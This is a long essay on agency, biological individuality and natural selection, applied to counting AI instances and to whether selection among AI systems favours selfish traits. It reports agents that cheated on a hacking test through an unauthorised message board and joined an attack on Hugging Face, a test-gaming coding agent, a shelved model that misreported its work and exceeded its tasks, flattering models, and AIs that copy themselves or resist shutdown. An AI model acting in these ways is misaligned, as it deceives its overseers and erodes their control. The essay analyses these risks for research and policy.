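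Levin's critics think that selection and ordinary mechanisms are enough. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) recognise two kinds of goal-directedness: adaptation, and the pursuit of goals that an animal represents in its mind, which requires a complex nervous system. They see no further kind that yeast, ferns and mammals share. They also think we can't infer a goal from behaviour alone, because animals reliably end up dead from all sorts of starting points, but death isn't their goal. Levin also argues that because minds evolved gradually, simpler ancestors must have had something like a mind. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that birds evolved gradually from wingless dinosaurs, but saying that those dinosaurs could fly to a lesser degree explains nothing.

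Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, objects that the original paper's target is too broad. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work that paper also criticises, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) that her idea of agency involves no conscious desire or intention and can be tested. Okasha comments in the same essay that "agency" often seems to be a fancy synonym for flexible behaviour.

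Levin's standard is whether treating cells as agents helps researchers predict and control them better, which is a reasonable way to choose methods for working with them. Success would not show that cells have goals in the way people do, and Levin and Resnik don't claim that it would.

Bourrat and Barron propose a simpler test, in which a thing is a candidate for having goals if it can maintain itself and, where applicable, reproduce after being moved to a random place in its normal environment. A bacterium passes, and so does a beehive, which beekeepers often move. A heart does not pass, because it works only when correctly connected to the rest of the body. Mobile DNA elements pass if they carry genes for their own copying enzymes, and otherwise only where other elements supply the enzymes.

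### Eight cases compared

These accounts emphasise the four properties in the table to different degrees. "Share one goal" means, in Okasha's evolutionary sense, that a thing's parts and traits evolved because they served the same end.

| | Belongs to a population under selection | Has a clear boundary | Parts share one goal | Senses and responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA strand | Yes, in Spiegelman's tubes | Yes | Trivially, since its parts can't spread separately | No |
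| Virus | Yes | A particle does, an infection may not | Mostly, apart from defective genomes | Barely |
| Transposable element | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cancer cell | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Animal | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Honeybee colony | Yes | Fairly clear | Mostly, except when queens fight | Yes |
| Aspen grove | Yes, among groves grown from seed | Fairly clear | Mostly | Yes, slowly |
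| Biosphere | Not at present | Roughly | No | Disputed |

A cancer cell senses and responds as well as many free-living cells do, but its traits have two different evolutionary purposes. Most of its machinery evolved because it helped whole animals reproduce, while its driver mutations spread because they helped cells outgrow their neighbours. The cells of the transmissible tumour in dogs are probably more unified in this respect, because selection has acted on them as parasites for thousands of years.

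The accounts disagree most about the biosphere. A planet that returned to a steady temperature after many kinds of disturbance might count as a simple agent by Levin and Resnik's standard, much like a thermostat. It would not count by Okasha's standard, because selection shaped its species for separate and often opposed ends, such as catching hares and escaping foxes.

### Selection without agents, and agents without selection

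The RNA in Spiegelman's tubes evolved without sensing anything or adjusting its behaviour. Since an enzyme did the copying, the RNA was barely an agent even in the weakest sense. Shorter strands became more common because they took less time to copy, and saying that the RNA "wanted" to be shorter adds nothing to that explanation. So the LessWrong commenter was wrong to say that selection needs a population of agents, unless "agent" means anything that selection acts on, in which case the claim is true by definition.

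Biologists already separate the two ideas in another way. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* describes theorists who treat genes as the units of selection but whole organisms as the "units of adaptation". On this view, selection changes how common genes are, but only organisms and a few tightly integrated groups have traits with a purpose.

An agent can also exist without a population. The last dodo presumably still looked for food and avoided danger, although there were no other dodos and so no selection among them. Its goals came from past selection, but goals can have other sources. If someone built a thinker in a workshop, it would have no ancestors, rivals or offspring. It would still have the kind of unity that Okasha finds in human agents if its goals fit together and its actions tended to further them. Dennett and Levin could count it as an agent too. Gardner's method would not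 help predict its behaviour, however, because selection would not have designed it to maximise fitness.

Selection could still act among the parts of such a thinker, even though it would not act on the thinker as a whole. This could leave the thinker's goals unchanged, as selection among blood cells does in a healthy person. It could also destroy the unity that made the thinker an agent, unless the thinker had something like an animal's defences against selfish genes and cells.

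## Whether an advanced AI system is one agent or many

Today's AI systems are harder to count than a thinker built in a workshop would be, because a company trains one set of weights and then runs it in a huge number of conversations and tasks at once. Each running copy is an *instance*. If two people ask the same assistant for advice, they use the same weights in separate conversations. Whether they consulted one AI or two depends on which of at least six things that could be "the AI" we count.

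| | What is copied | What can differ | What ends it | Goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole file, exactly | Nothing, until further training | Deletion of every copy | No single set that holds in every context |
| One instance | Its transcript and stored internal data | Inputs, random choices, notes | Loss of its transcript | Usually the task in its instructions |
| Persona (a character that recurs across conversations) | A pattern of behaviour, imperfectly | Skill, knowledge, the model underneath | Training or instructions that no longer produce it | Often fairly stable values |
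| Team of instances with tools | Instructions, shared notes, linking software | Members, roles, models | Loss of contact between members | Sometimes |
| Series of model versions | Name, training methods, parts of the character | Weights and abilities | The developer's decision to stop | Only those that training carries over |
| All the code and hardware | Parts of it, at different rates | Almost everything | Loss of power or repairs | None by default |

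These units overlap. One set of weights can produce several personas, and one persona can appear in millions of instances.

### Copying, forking and merging

Copying a file of weights duplicates everything the model learned in training, whereas identical twins share their genes but must each learn to read. An operator can also *fork* an instance by copying its transcript partway through a task, so that two instances continue from the same history. Pausing an instance is just as easy, because it can resume from a stored transcript a year later, unchanged.

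Copies of a language model soon differ in small ways even if they get the same instructions. The model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually choosing at random according to probabilities it calculates. If each choice were between two tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, two copies would agree on any one token 82% of the time, but on 20 in a row only about 2% of the time. The copies might still give the same advice in different words.

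Copies can also merge what they have learned. For example, suppose two copies of a network each have a single weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. One trains on an example best fit by a weight of 3, which raises its weight by 0.6, and the other trains on an example best fit by a weight of 5, which raises its weight by 1.0. Averaging these changes gives both copies a weight of 0.8, the same weight one network would reach by learning from both examples together. Merging is less reliable when copies have trained apart for a long time, because averaging the weights of two networks that work well can produce one that works badly.

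Computers that run the same model weights can also pass internal data directly to one another, without putting it into words. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report that Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than today's best, draws on about eight million numbers of such data to predict the 101st token of a text. These come from 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers.

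### What a user talks to

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) asks which of these things a user is talking to. He calls it a *quasi-agent*, something that behaves as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it really does. As Beckmann and Butlin summarise his criteria, it should process what the user types and produce the replies, last through the conversation, and be a single system. Its apparent beliefs and desires should also be coherent and match those that a theory would assign to it.

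The weights fit these criteria poorly, because they don't change during a conversation and they produce such different behaviour in different contexts that no one set of beliefs and desires fits it all. The hardware fits them no better, because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, while each machine handles many other conversations at the same time.

A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing takes place. Similarly, a basket on a shopping website remains the same basket even though different machines may store it at different times. But some services switch models partway through a conversation, for example to send a hard question to a slower model that reasons at length. Chalmers therefore prefers the *thread*, a series of virtual instances in which each receives the conversation's memory from the previous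 one.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. He argues that only the transcript and the weights connect one step of processing with the next, and that these are too little to make a persisting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model carries forward far richer information than the words. But anyone who has the weights and the transcript can recalculate the eight million numbers that hold this information, which seems to weaken their reply. People who want to predict an instance's next reply can still treat the instance as one continuing thing without settling this dispute.

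Beckmann and Butlin also take personas seriously as candidates, partly because of experiments on *emergent misalignment*. In these experiments, models trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, then behaved like a broadly malicious character in unrelated conversations. Other researchers have found patterns in models' internal activity that correspond to character traits. So a persona can be fairly stable and have causes inside the model, and one change in training can alter it in every conversation. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether to count one persona per conversation or one per model, and they allow that there may be no single correct answer.

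### Too much unity, or too little

In *The Pando Problem*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) compares AI systems to Pando, an aspen grove that can count as one plant or as thousands of trunks. Kulveit adds that a persona could probably move to a different model if that model were trained on enough examples of the persona's behaviour. A persona may therefore outlast the weights that first produced it, and the reverse can also happen.

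Kulveit thinks that assuming AI systems have human-like individuality leads people into two opposite mistakes. They may expect stable goals from a system whose behaviour shifts with its context, and so read too much into how it answers an artificial ethical dilemma. Or they may overlook cooperation among instances that seem separate. Many safety plans use one AI to check another, assuming that each has its own interests. Kulveit illustrates the problem with a sword fight between your own hands, each holding a toothpick. It is hard to make the fight real, because whatever controls one hand knows too much about what the other will do.

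Copies of a model might cooperate for a similar reason, even without exchanging messages. Suppose an instance has to decide whether to report another instance's mistake. Its choice is good evidence of what copies in the same position will choose, and it may take this into account when deciding. Kulveit offers these ideas as intuitions rather than experimental results. The comparison with hands is also limited, because one brain controls both hands throughout the fight, while two instances may have different instructions and no access to each other's reasoning.

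Even one instance may be only part of an agent. To act effectively, an agent needs goals, knowledge of its situation, the ability to plan and a way to carry out its plans. In a company, a charter can set the goals, market researchers can provide the knowledge, directors can make the plans and staff can carry them out. An AI system could likewise take its goal from a written instruction, its plan from one model and its actions from another program. Without the instruction, the planning model might have no goal to pursue. It is unclear how far engineers can separate these functions, since training a model to plan well could also give it goals of its own.

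### Ellen's case against counting

Remmelt Ellen doubts that there is a clear line between one AI and many, in hardware as well as software. Computer parts are standardised, so a part from one machine can work in another. Fast links let distant parts work closely together, and two data centres can exchange more information in seconds than two people could in a lifetime of talking. An AI that kept replacing worn parts and connecting new ones would have no fixed boundary like an animal's skin. Its code could also be spread over many places, whereas nearly every cell in an animal contains a full set of DNA. Ellen therefore describes its code as a pool stored across a population of parts.

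One reader objected that an AI's designers could make these choices differently. They could store all the code at every site, compare the copies to correct errors, and keep the whole system within a fixed boundary. Ellen also points out that computer parts depend on each other more rigidly than the parts of an animal, since a single broken transistor can disable a circuit. On Godfrey-Smith's scale of integration, that dependence makes the system more like an individual. Ellen's reasons show that it may be hard to say where an AI ends, but something without a clear boundary can still have one set of goals, and its components may or may not evolve.

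### General intelligence spread over a network

Most safety methods assume that a developer will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single system that it can test before release. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that AGI may instead appear first in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They call this *patchwork AGI*. In one of their examples, one agent finds company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a coordinator writes a financial report that none of the others could have produced.

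They think such a network could become an agent in its own right, as a corporation arguably does, with aims that differ from its members'. It could also work more like a market, in which prices coordinate people who have no common aim. In that case AGI would be a "state of affairs" rather than an entity, and there might be no single set of goals to align.

Tomašev and colleagues base part of their case on the weaknesses of individual models. In December 2025 they wrote that most models could manage only software tasks that take a person less than three hours, a limit that is now out of date. Their economic argument doesn't depend on those weaknesses. A business has no reason to pay for the most capable model if a cheaper, specialised one does the job, so networks of different models could spread even if one model could do everything. The researchers recommend watching for tasks that a group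 can regularly do but no member can do alone, since tests of individual agents would miss that ability.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof shows that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth external force, can reach unlimited speed in finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, all using the same internal model. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

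OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could send each other messages. It asked some groups to prove that the motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Instances with the same weights worked towards contradictory conclusions because their instructions differed. OpenAI later collected useful ideas from the groups and passed them on in new instructions, which combined some of what the groups had learned without changing any weights. During the project, it also moved the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further.

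Counting by weights gives one model and then its successor, while counting by instances gives about 10,000 agents in the successful group. Counting by organisation gives one team that kept its work when the model changed. In this project the agents produced about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message per 48,000 tokens. Much of the work therefore seems to have happened within separate instances, so the team was far from a single stream of thought.

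Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, say that the search resembles evolution because the agents tried variants, kept promising ones and passed useful information to later attempts. On that description, the population consists mainly of ideas for the proof, so counting the many agents involved doesn't show what varied and spread among them.

### A group that nobody set up

OpenAI planned the mathematics project, but agents can also organise without permission. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) published an investigation, conducted with Redwood Research, of agents that OpenAI had been testing for hacking ability. Each agent had its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised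 message board in one week of July. They used it to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

One agent set up the board and later handed its work to another, which had the same task and a larger computing budget. The successor directed much of the research into cheating. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) also reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and developed their own management rules as a group.

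Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, which resembles the self-sacrifice of worker bees. Many of the agents recruited for this may have had little to lose, because they had seen forbidden answers, which they thought would disqualify them, or were close to the end of their runs. One reasoned that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero". But others did risk failing their tasks to help the group.

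Shared weights may have made cooperation easier, but the evidence doesn't show that they caused it. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, which could help each of them with its own task. Agents with different weights would have had the same reason. About 500 of the agents that used the board did not join the attack, and at least one stayed out because it judged the attack malicious. METR couldn't run the main model, so it couldn't repeat the events under different conditions. To separate the effects of shared weights and shared goals, an experiment would need to give copies of one model rival goals and give different models a common goal.

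Each way of counting suggests different precautions. If there were 1,200 agents, their developer needs to control the channels between them as well as each agent's behaviour. If there was one organisation, removing its founder might have achieved little, since a successor had already taken over. If the model is what matters, retraining or withdrawing it would affect nearly all the agents.

### When many instances act as one

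For some purposes, it makes sense to treat all these instances as one agent. Tomašev and colleagues expect copies of one model to have fewer conflicting aims than a group of people, and point out that a coordinating agent can communicate with every member directly, without layers of managers. The members of a mathematics group came close to Okasha's unity of purpose, because they all worked on the same problem and none stood to gain from another's failure.

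Copies of an AI system with the same weights can still pursue different outcomes. The goal "prove this theorem" is the same outcome for every copy, but "win this auction for my client" depends on who the client is. Two shopping agents with identical weights and identically worded goals could therefore bid against each other. Agents with different weights could act as one if they pursued the same outcome and could coordinate.

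The most useful count also depends on why one is counting. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article about liability for harm, distinguishes two kinds of identity. *Thin* identity connects each action of an AI to a responsible person or company. In the July incident, that would be OpenAI, which ran the agents, whether one counted two models or 1,200 instances. *Thick* identity sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can influence the AIs' own behaviour.

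To provide both, *How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AIs, that could hold property and be sued. The AIs running such a company would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. The article predicts that these incentives, together with selection among the companies, would produce coherent units, so courts would not have to identify them in advance. The prediction depends on AIs being able to recognise which others share their goals.

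The best unit for predicting behaviour is the one whose goals make the predictions accurate. That might be a persona if we want to predict how an assistant will treat a rude user, an instance for which file a coding agent will open next, and a team for whether a project will continue after one member stops.

Selection can't act on weights that are identical in every instance of an AI system, but it can act on the instances' notes and methods, which can vary and some of which can spread more than others. A fleet of instances could therefore count as one agent when we predict its behavior and still contain a population that selection can act on, just as a mouse is one animal but contains a population of cells.

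### People and their AI as one unit

Another possibility is to draw the boundary around people and machines together. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Paul Rainey considers whether people and AI could merge into a new evolutionary individual, as two microbes once merged into the complex cell. He describes three routes:

- AI systems last and improve through retraining without reproducing. They change which people do well, but the combination of person and AI has no offspring.
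- AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve as separate lineages, then form lasting partnerships with people.
- Children receive AI systems derived from those their parents used, so that the combination passes from one generation to the next.

Rainey considers the third route the clearest candidate. It would require only a reliable rule about who receives which AI, with no change to human genes. Families already pass on some devices, accounts and data, but this is weak inheritance. If most children got a standard assistant from the same few companies, a successful pairing of person and AI would be no more heritable than most pairings of animals and gut microbes. Developers also replace their models many times within a human generation, so only records, settings and habits that survived each replacement could pass from parent to child.

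Businesses might make the change faster. They vary and compete, but they don't normally have offspring that resemble them. Rainey suggests that they could if an AI held a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions. A copy of the AI could then start a similar firm with new staff. Competition would favour the combinations of business and AI that produced such offspring most reliably. Firms would also tend to select, train and keep people who complied with the AI's routines.

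Rainey calls this analysis speculative, but he uses the history of the complex cell to warn that people could become the subordinate partner in a merger with AI. One of the cell's two original partners gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which has lost most of its genes. In a merger of people and AI, selection would not favor people just because they had created the AI.

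## Selection among many AI systems

There are many AI systems, however one counts them. Companies sell rival models, customers adapt those models to their own work, and developers replace old versions with new ones that share much of their design. The objection that selection would have nothing to act on therefore fails for AI systems, and the dispute is about which traits selection would favour.

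### From variation to selfishness

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks makes the best-known case for pessimism in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which starts from Lewontin's conditions. AI systems vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. New systems resemble earlier ones because developers modify existing systems, reuse their designs and training data, or imitate rivals. Some kinds spread further because more people adopt or copy them. Web browsers changed in the same way. Chrome gained features that attracted users, Internet Explorer fell behind, and Microsoft eventually built a new browser on Chrome's underlying technology.

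None of this is bad for people, since a browser usually spreads because people like it. The trouble starts when companies and armies hand more decisions to AIs to avoid falling behind. A company might check every advertisement its AI writes, stop checking after a year without mistakes, and later give the AI a bank account and a vague instruction to find customers. Some companies will also loosen the limits on their AIs, for example from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law". An AI with looser limits has more options, so Hendrycks expects it to get better results and be copied more often.

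Only some steps in this argument need competition:

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| AI systems vary | Differences between systems |
| New systems resemble earlier ones | Copying, modification or imitation |
| Some kinds become more common | Differences in spread or survival |
| People give AIs more power and fewer limits | Competition among companies or armies |
| Selfish traits become more common | Differences in spread or survival, if people don't select against those traits |
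| Selfish AIs drive out well-behaved ones | Competition for customers, computing power or control |

Hendrycks writes that natural selection depends on competition, so worldwide coordination could thwart it. But his own three conditions for natural selection don't require competition. He compares an AI that is easy to shut down with one so tied into daily operations that shutting it down is a nuisance. Suppose there are 1,000 of each, and owners retire 20% of the first kind every year but only 5% of the second. After ten years, about 107 of the first kind and 599 of the second will be left, so the hard-to-remove share rises from 50% to 85%. This is persistence selection, and it happens without either kind taking anything from the other. A treaty that ended the race between companies wouldn't stop it, though owners might then have less reason to put up with AIs that are hard to remove.

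His historical evidence concerns the step that does need competition. Engineers could inspect the explicit rules of IBM's chess program Deep Blue, but they traded that transparency for neural networks that performed better. This shows that developers will give up one safety property for performance, but not that the resulting AIs are selfish.

Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly, for behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends, and says that taking over a person's job often qualifies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build smarter AIs that happen to be harder to interpret. An obedient AI could be selfish in this sense, so evidence that selfish AIs are spreading would not by itself show that deceptive or power-seeking AIs are spreading.

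### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that these conditions leave open who or what does the selecting. Dogs also meet the conditions, and many breeds became docile because people killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding. A population is domesticated in this sense if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is domesticated because people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. They accuse Hendrycks of defining natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then drawing conclusions that hold only for "blind" selection, which has no breeder.

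Their other reasons come from Godfrey-Smith's work on how Darwinian a population is. AI developers borrow ideas from rival product lines and redesign their systems in large leaps. Both practices make it harder for small inherited advantages to build up along one lineage.

Domesticated AIs can still be dangerous. An army could breed AIs to kill, much as people have bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the traits of a domesticated population depend on what its breeders want, and most companies don't want an AI that seeks power.

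They also deny that competition between companies must erode safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because of better engineering, regulation and customers who care about crashes. After the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. AI is harder to regulate because people can use it for almost anything and engineers don't understand its inner workings. But early plant breeders knew nothing about genes and still produced useful crops, although their potatoes were sometimes poisonous.

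The airline comparison seems weaker than the one with dogs. A plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, whereas a false report that a user never notices does no harm to the AI's developer. Suppose two assistants each complete 70% of their tasks, but one admits its failures and the other always reports success. If users catch a tenth of the false reports, the second assistant seems to succeed 97% of the time. Users would prefer the honest one only if each false report they caught outweighed nine of the other's successes, so people can end up selecting for a trait that none of them wants.

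Boudry and Friederich argue that deception can't explain where an AI's selfishness came from, because an AI would hide selfish motives only if it already had some. They add that a properly Darwinian account would need many generations of AIs, each slightly more selfish than the last, without designers noticing and selecting against the trait. Their first point doesn't address the assistant that overstates its success, because overstating only has to earn better ratings and requires no motives. Developers who caught the habit could train it away, though, so the second point still applies.

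Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs that "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision as computer viruses do, would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they competed for computing power and money over many generations. Boudry and Friederich can't rule out that someone will release such AIs by accident or on purpose. But they add that intelligent AIs in charge of their own reproduction might plan their own evolution, and then selection would not be blind either.

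### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are more worried in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. Eörs Szathmáry had earlier helped develop the idea of major transitions in evolution. The paper considers AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In a *breeder* scenario, people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Experiments with digital organisms suggest what to expect from an ecosystem. In Tierra, for example, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and parasites evolve among them.

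The two scenarios closely match domesticated and feral AI, so both sides agree on which of the two to fear. Boudry answered the paper in a long online essay, and the two sides disagree on four points.

Researchers disagree about whether current work is moving towards an ecosystem of AI systems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the tests, which are standard sets of programming problems, so this is still breeding. He is right about that, but breeding didn't prevent cheating. Lo and Zhao report that one of the system's agents got a perfect score on a test meant to detect made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

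Another disagreement is over whether many people selecting AIs separately still count as a breeder. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public. A developer may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement and a criminal for skill at hacking. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers with different tastes bred the crops of medieval Europe, and that varied tastes make it less likely that all AIs will end up selfish. If a platform picks an addictive AI, he blames the platform's pursuit of profit, as with cigarettes. Whether the platform meant any harm makes little difference when predicting which AIs will spread. Prevention does depend on whether someone is doing the selecting, because a government can regulate a platform, but nobody would be in charge of a feral AI.

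They also disagree about whether more capable AIs will be harder to control. Breeding animals for milk or fur doesn't make them harder to manage, but people select AIs for intelligence, the advantage that lets people stay in control. Boudry points to chess programs, which far surpass the best human players and are as easy to control as ever. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent can write software and use other people's computers. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, reports that Szathmáry and his coauthors want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

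The last disagreement is about how bad an escape would be. Imperfect attempts to remove feral AIs would favour those best at evading removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose each clean-up deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of a variant that hides better, and the survivors multiply again in between. A variant that starts as one copy in 1,000 would make up about half the population after three clean-ups. Boudry accepts this logic and thinks some AIs probably will go feral one day. But he expects an arms race that neither side wins outright, as with computer viruses, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Humans did wipe out many large animals, but he attributes this to a uniquely intelligent species meeting much less intelligent ones, and says feral AIs would have to face well-behaved AIs.

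### The exchange in July 2026

Boudry published a short version of his criticism in PNAS in July, arguing that the original paper overstated how close a dangerous Darwinian regime is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that society should not wait for certainty when its own collapse is a possible outcome. They also argued that breeding can go wrong even under full human control, because people can judge complex AIs only by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if an AI fails catastrophically in one task out of a million, a test of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. Over a billion tasks in use, the AI would fail about 1,000 times.

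On timing, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or spread to other machines by exploiting security flaws. They grant that these abilities didn't come from evolution, but say they would allow an ecosystem to form. That seems right, though the copies would also need to vary and to last long enough outside a laboratory for selection to act on them.

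In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that the precautionary principle ignores the harm of going without a technology, and argues that opposition to nuclear power led to many deaths from fossil fuel pollution. He also observes that dog breeders always judged dogs by outward traits. On deception, he argues that a moth with misleading wing patterns benefits because its genes spread, whereas a language model's future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. This is hard to square with his earlier essay, which says that deceptive behaviour seems to reduce a model's fitness because companies retrain models that show it. If getting caught hurts a model's chances of spreading, then deceiving people successfully must protect those chances.

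In practice, the two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. They mostly disagree about whether selection by companies and users is already a danger, and how urgently governments should act.

Neither side had said how a regulator could tell a breeder scenario from an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking any AI deployment for five properties:

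- It can copy itself or start new instances without a person's approval.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, user engagement or success at avoiding detection.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser, a cloud account or a robot.

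Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records of what each version inherited and to meet fixed conditions before release, such as passing shutdown tests specified in advance and preventing unsupervised self-deployment. These are mostly yes-or-no rules rather than measured quantities. Many ordinary AI products arguably have four of the five properties already, since they keep memories, go through repeated fine-tuning, compete for users and can browse the web. Much would therefore depend on how a regulator weighed the first property against the others.

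### A model of faster adaptation

Everyone in this debate assumes that AI could evolve faster than living things. Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to compare three ways AI could adapt. Their results are theorems and simulations, not measurements of real AI systems.

Each individual in the model chooses action A with probability f and otherwise chooses action B. In each generation only one action pays off, and it is the same one for everyone: A with probability p, B with probability 1 − p. Individuals that chose correctly leave m offspring, and the rest leave none. A lineage's expected growth rate, on a logarithmic scale, is

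ln(m) + p × ln(f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f equals p. A lineage that always chose the likelier action would die out the first time the other one paid off. *Growth regret* is the growth that a lineage loses by having the wrong f:

R = p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already chooses A 60% of the time, while the others still choose it 40% of the time. R is 0.081 for the others, so their lineage grows about 8% less per generation than the well-adapted lineage.

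In the *Darwinian* version, behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population adapts only as the rare lineage with the right behaviour takes over. That lineage needs about 114 generations (ln(10,000)/0.081) to reach half the population. In the simulations, the population's regret took an average of 145 generations to fall to 1% of its starting value. Making the lineage ten times rarer at the start would add about 28 generations. Lo and Zhao call this delay the *seed penalty*. If no individual starts with the right behaviour, the population never adapts, because the model leaves out mutation.

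In the *Lamarckian* version, members of the badly adapted lineage learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned. If each generation closes 10% of the remaining gap, regret falls to 1% in about 22 generations. No well-adapted individual has to exist at the start. In the *agent-directed* version, the lineage also tries variants of its behaviour. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half, and an evaluator picks the best. The same improvement takes 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten.

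Suppose, however, that the evaluator has the wrong target, 0.55 instead of 0.6. The searching lineage then settles at 0.55, and trying more variants only gets it there sooner. Its score keeps improving by the evaluator's standard, but R never falls below 0.005. Selection still favours individuals at 0.6, but so weakly that, starting from one in 10,000, they would need roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population.

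The model makes learning and search look easy, because every attempt moves towards the target. It also defines the right behaviour as whatever leaves the most offspring. If the environment is a market, selection would correct AIs towards what sells, which may not be what people would want if they knew more. The model supports Boudry and Friederich's distinction between directed change and blind selection, but it gives little reason to be reassured by directed change unless the evaluator's target is right.

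### What people have selected so far

A recent decision by OpenAI fits the domestication reply well, because the company acted like a breeder rejecting an unwanted trait. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI cancelled a launch planned for October 2026 after internal tests. Astra had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and had gone beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

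The same case also supports the other side. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Astra had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. So an improvement OpenAI wanted came with unwanted behaviour, much like the trade-off between usefulness and control that Müller and colleagues describe. OpenAI is still refining the underlying model, so shelving Astra works against the unwanted traits only if its successors don't inherit them, and OpenAI can reject only what its tests detect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were also products of breeding, since OpenAI had trained the models and set up the test.

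Evidence that users reward unwanted traits is clearest for flattery. Hendrycks predicted this in 2023 from reasoning alone, arguing that people who reward answers they believe are right also reward answers that repeat their mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and that people who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. Users had rewarded flattery in individual replies, then complained about the model that resulted. Boudry himself says that pressure from companies, regulators and consumers has made AIs "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". A flattering assistant resembles a domesticated animal more than a wild one, but it can still mislead people who rely on it.

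Boudry also cites an analysis by Will Rinehart, who found that newer models score better on alignment tests and that competition has pushed companies to build better alignment tools. This is evidence for domestication, although a better score can also mean that a model has adapted to the test. To find out which is happening, researchers would need to know which variants developers kept, which they dropped and why. The lineage records that Rana and Singh propose would supply part of that information.

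## Selection inside a single AI system

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry have made the fullest case that an AI with no rivals would still evolve. Their theory concerns a future AI that could maintain itself without people, which would include mining ore and making its own chips. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, such an AI would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for living things, and the only way to be safe from it is not to build it. Ellen doesn't expect anyone to build one in the next few years.

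The argument has five steps:

1. Hardware wears out, so the AI has to use its existing parts to make new ones.
2. The parts differ in microscopic ways, and the code they store changes as the AI learns.
3. Some variants affect the world in ways that lead the AI to keep or copy more of them.
4. A controller inside the AI can track and correct only a small fraction of these effects.
5. The variants that escape correction build up, and they favour conditions that suit hardware and not people.

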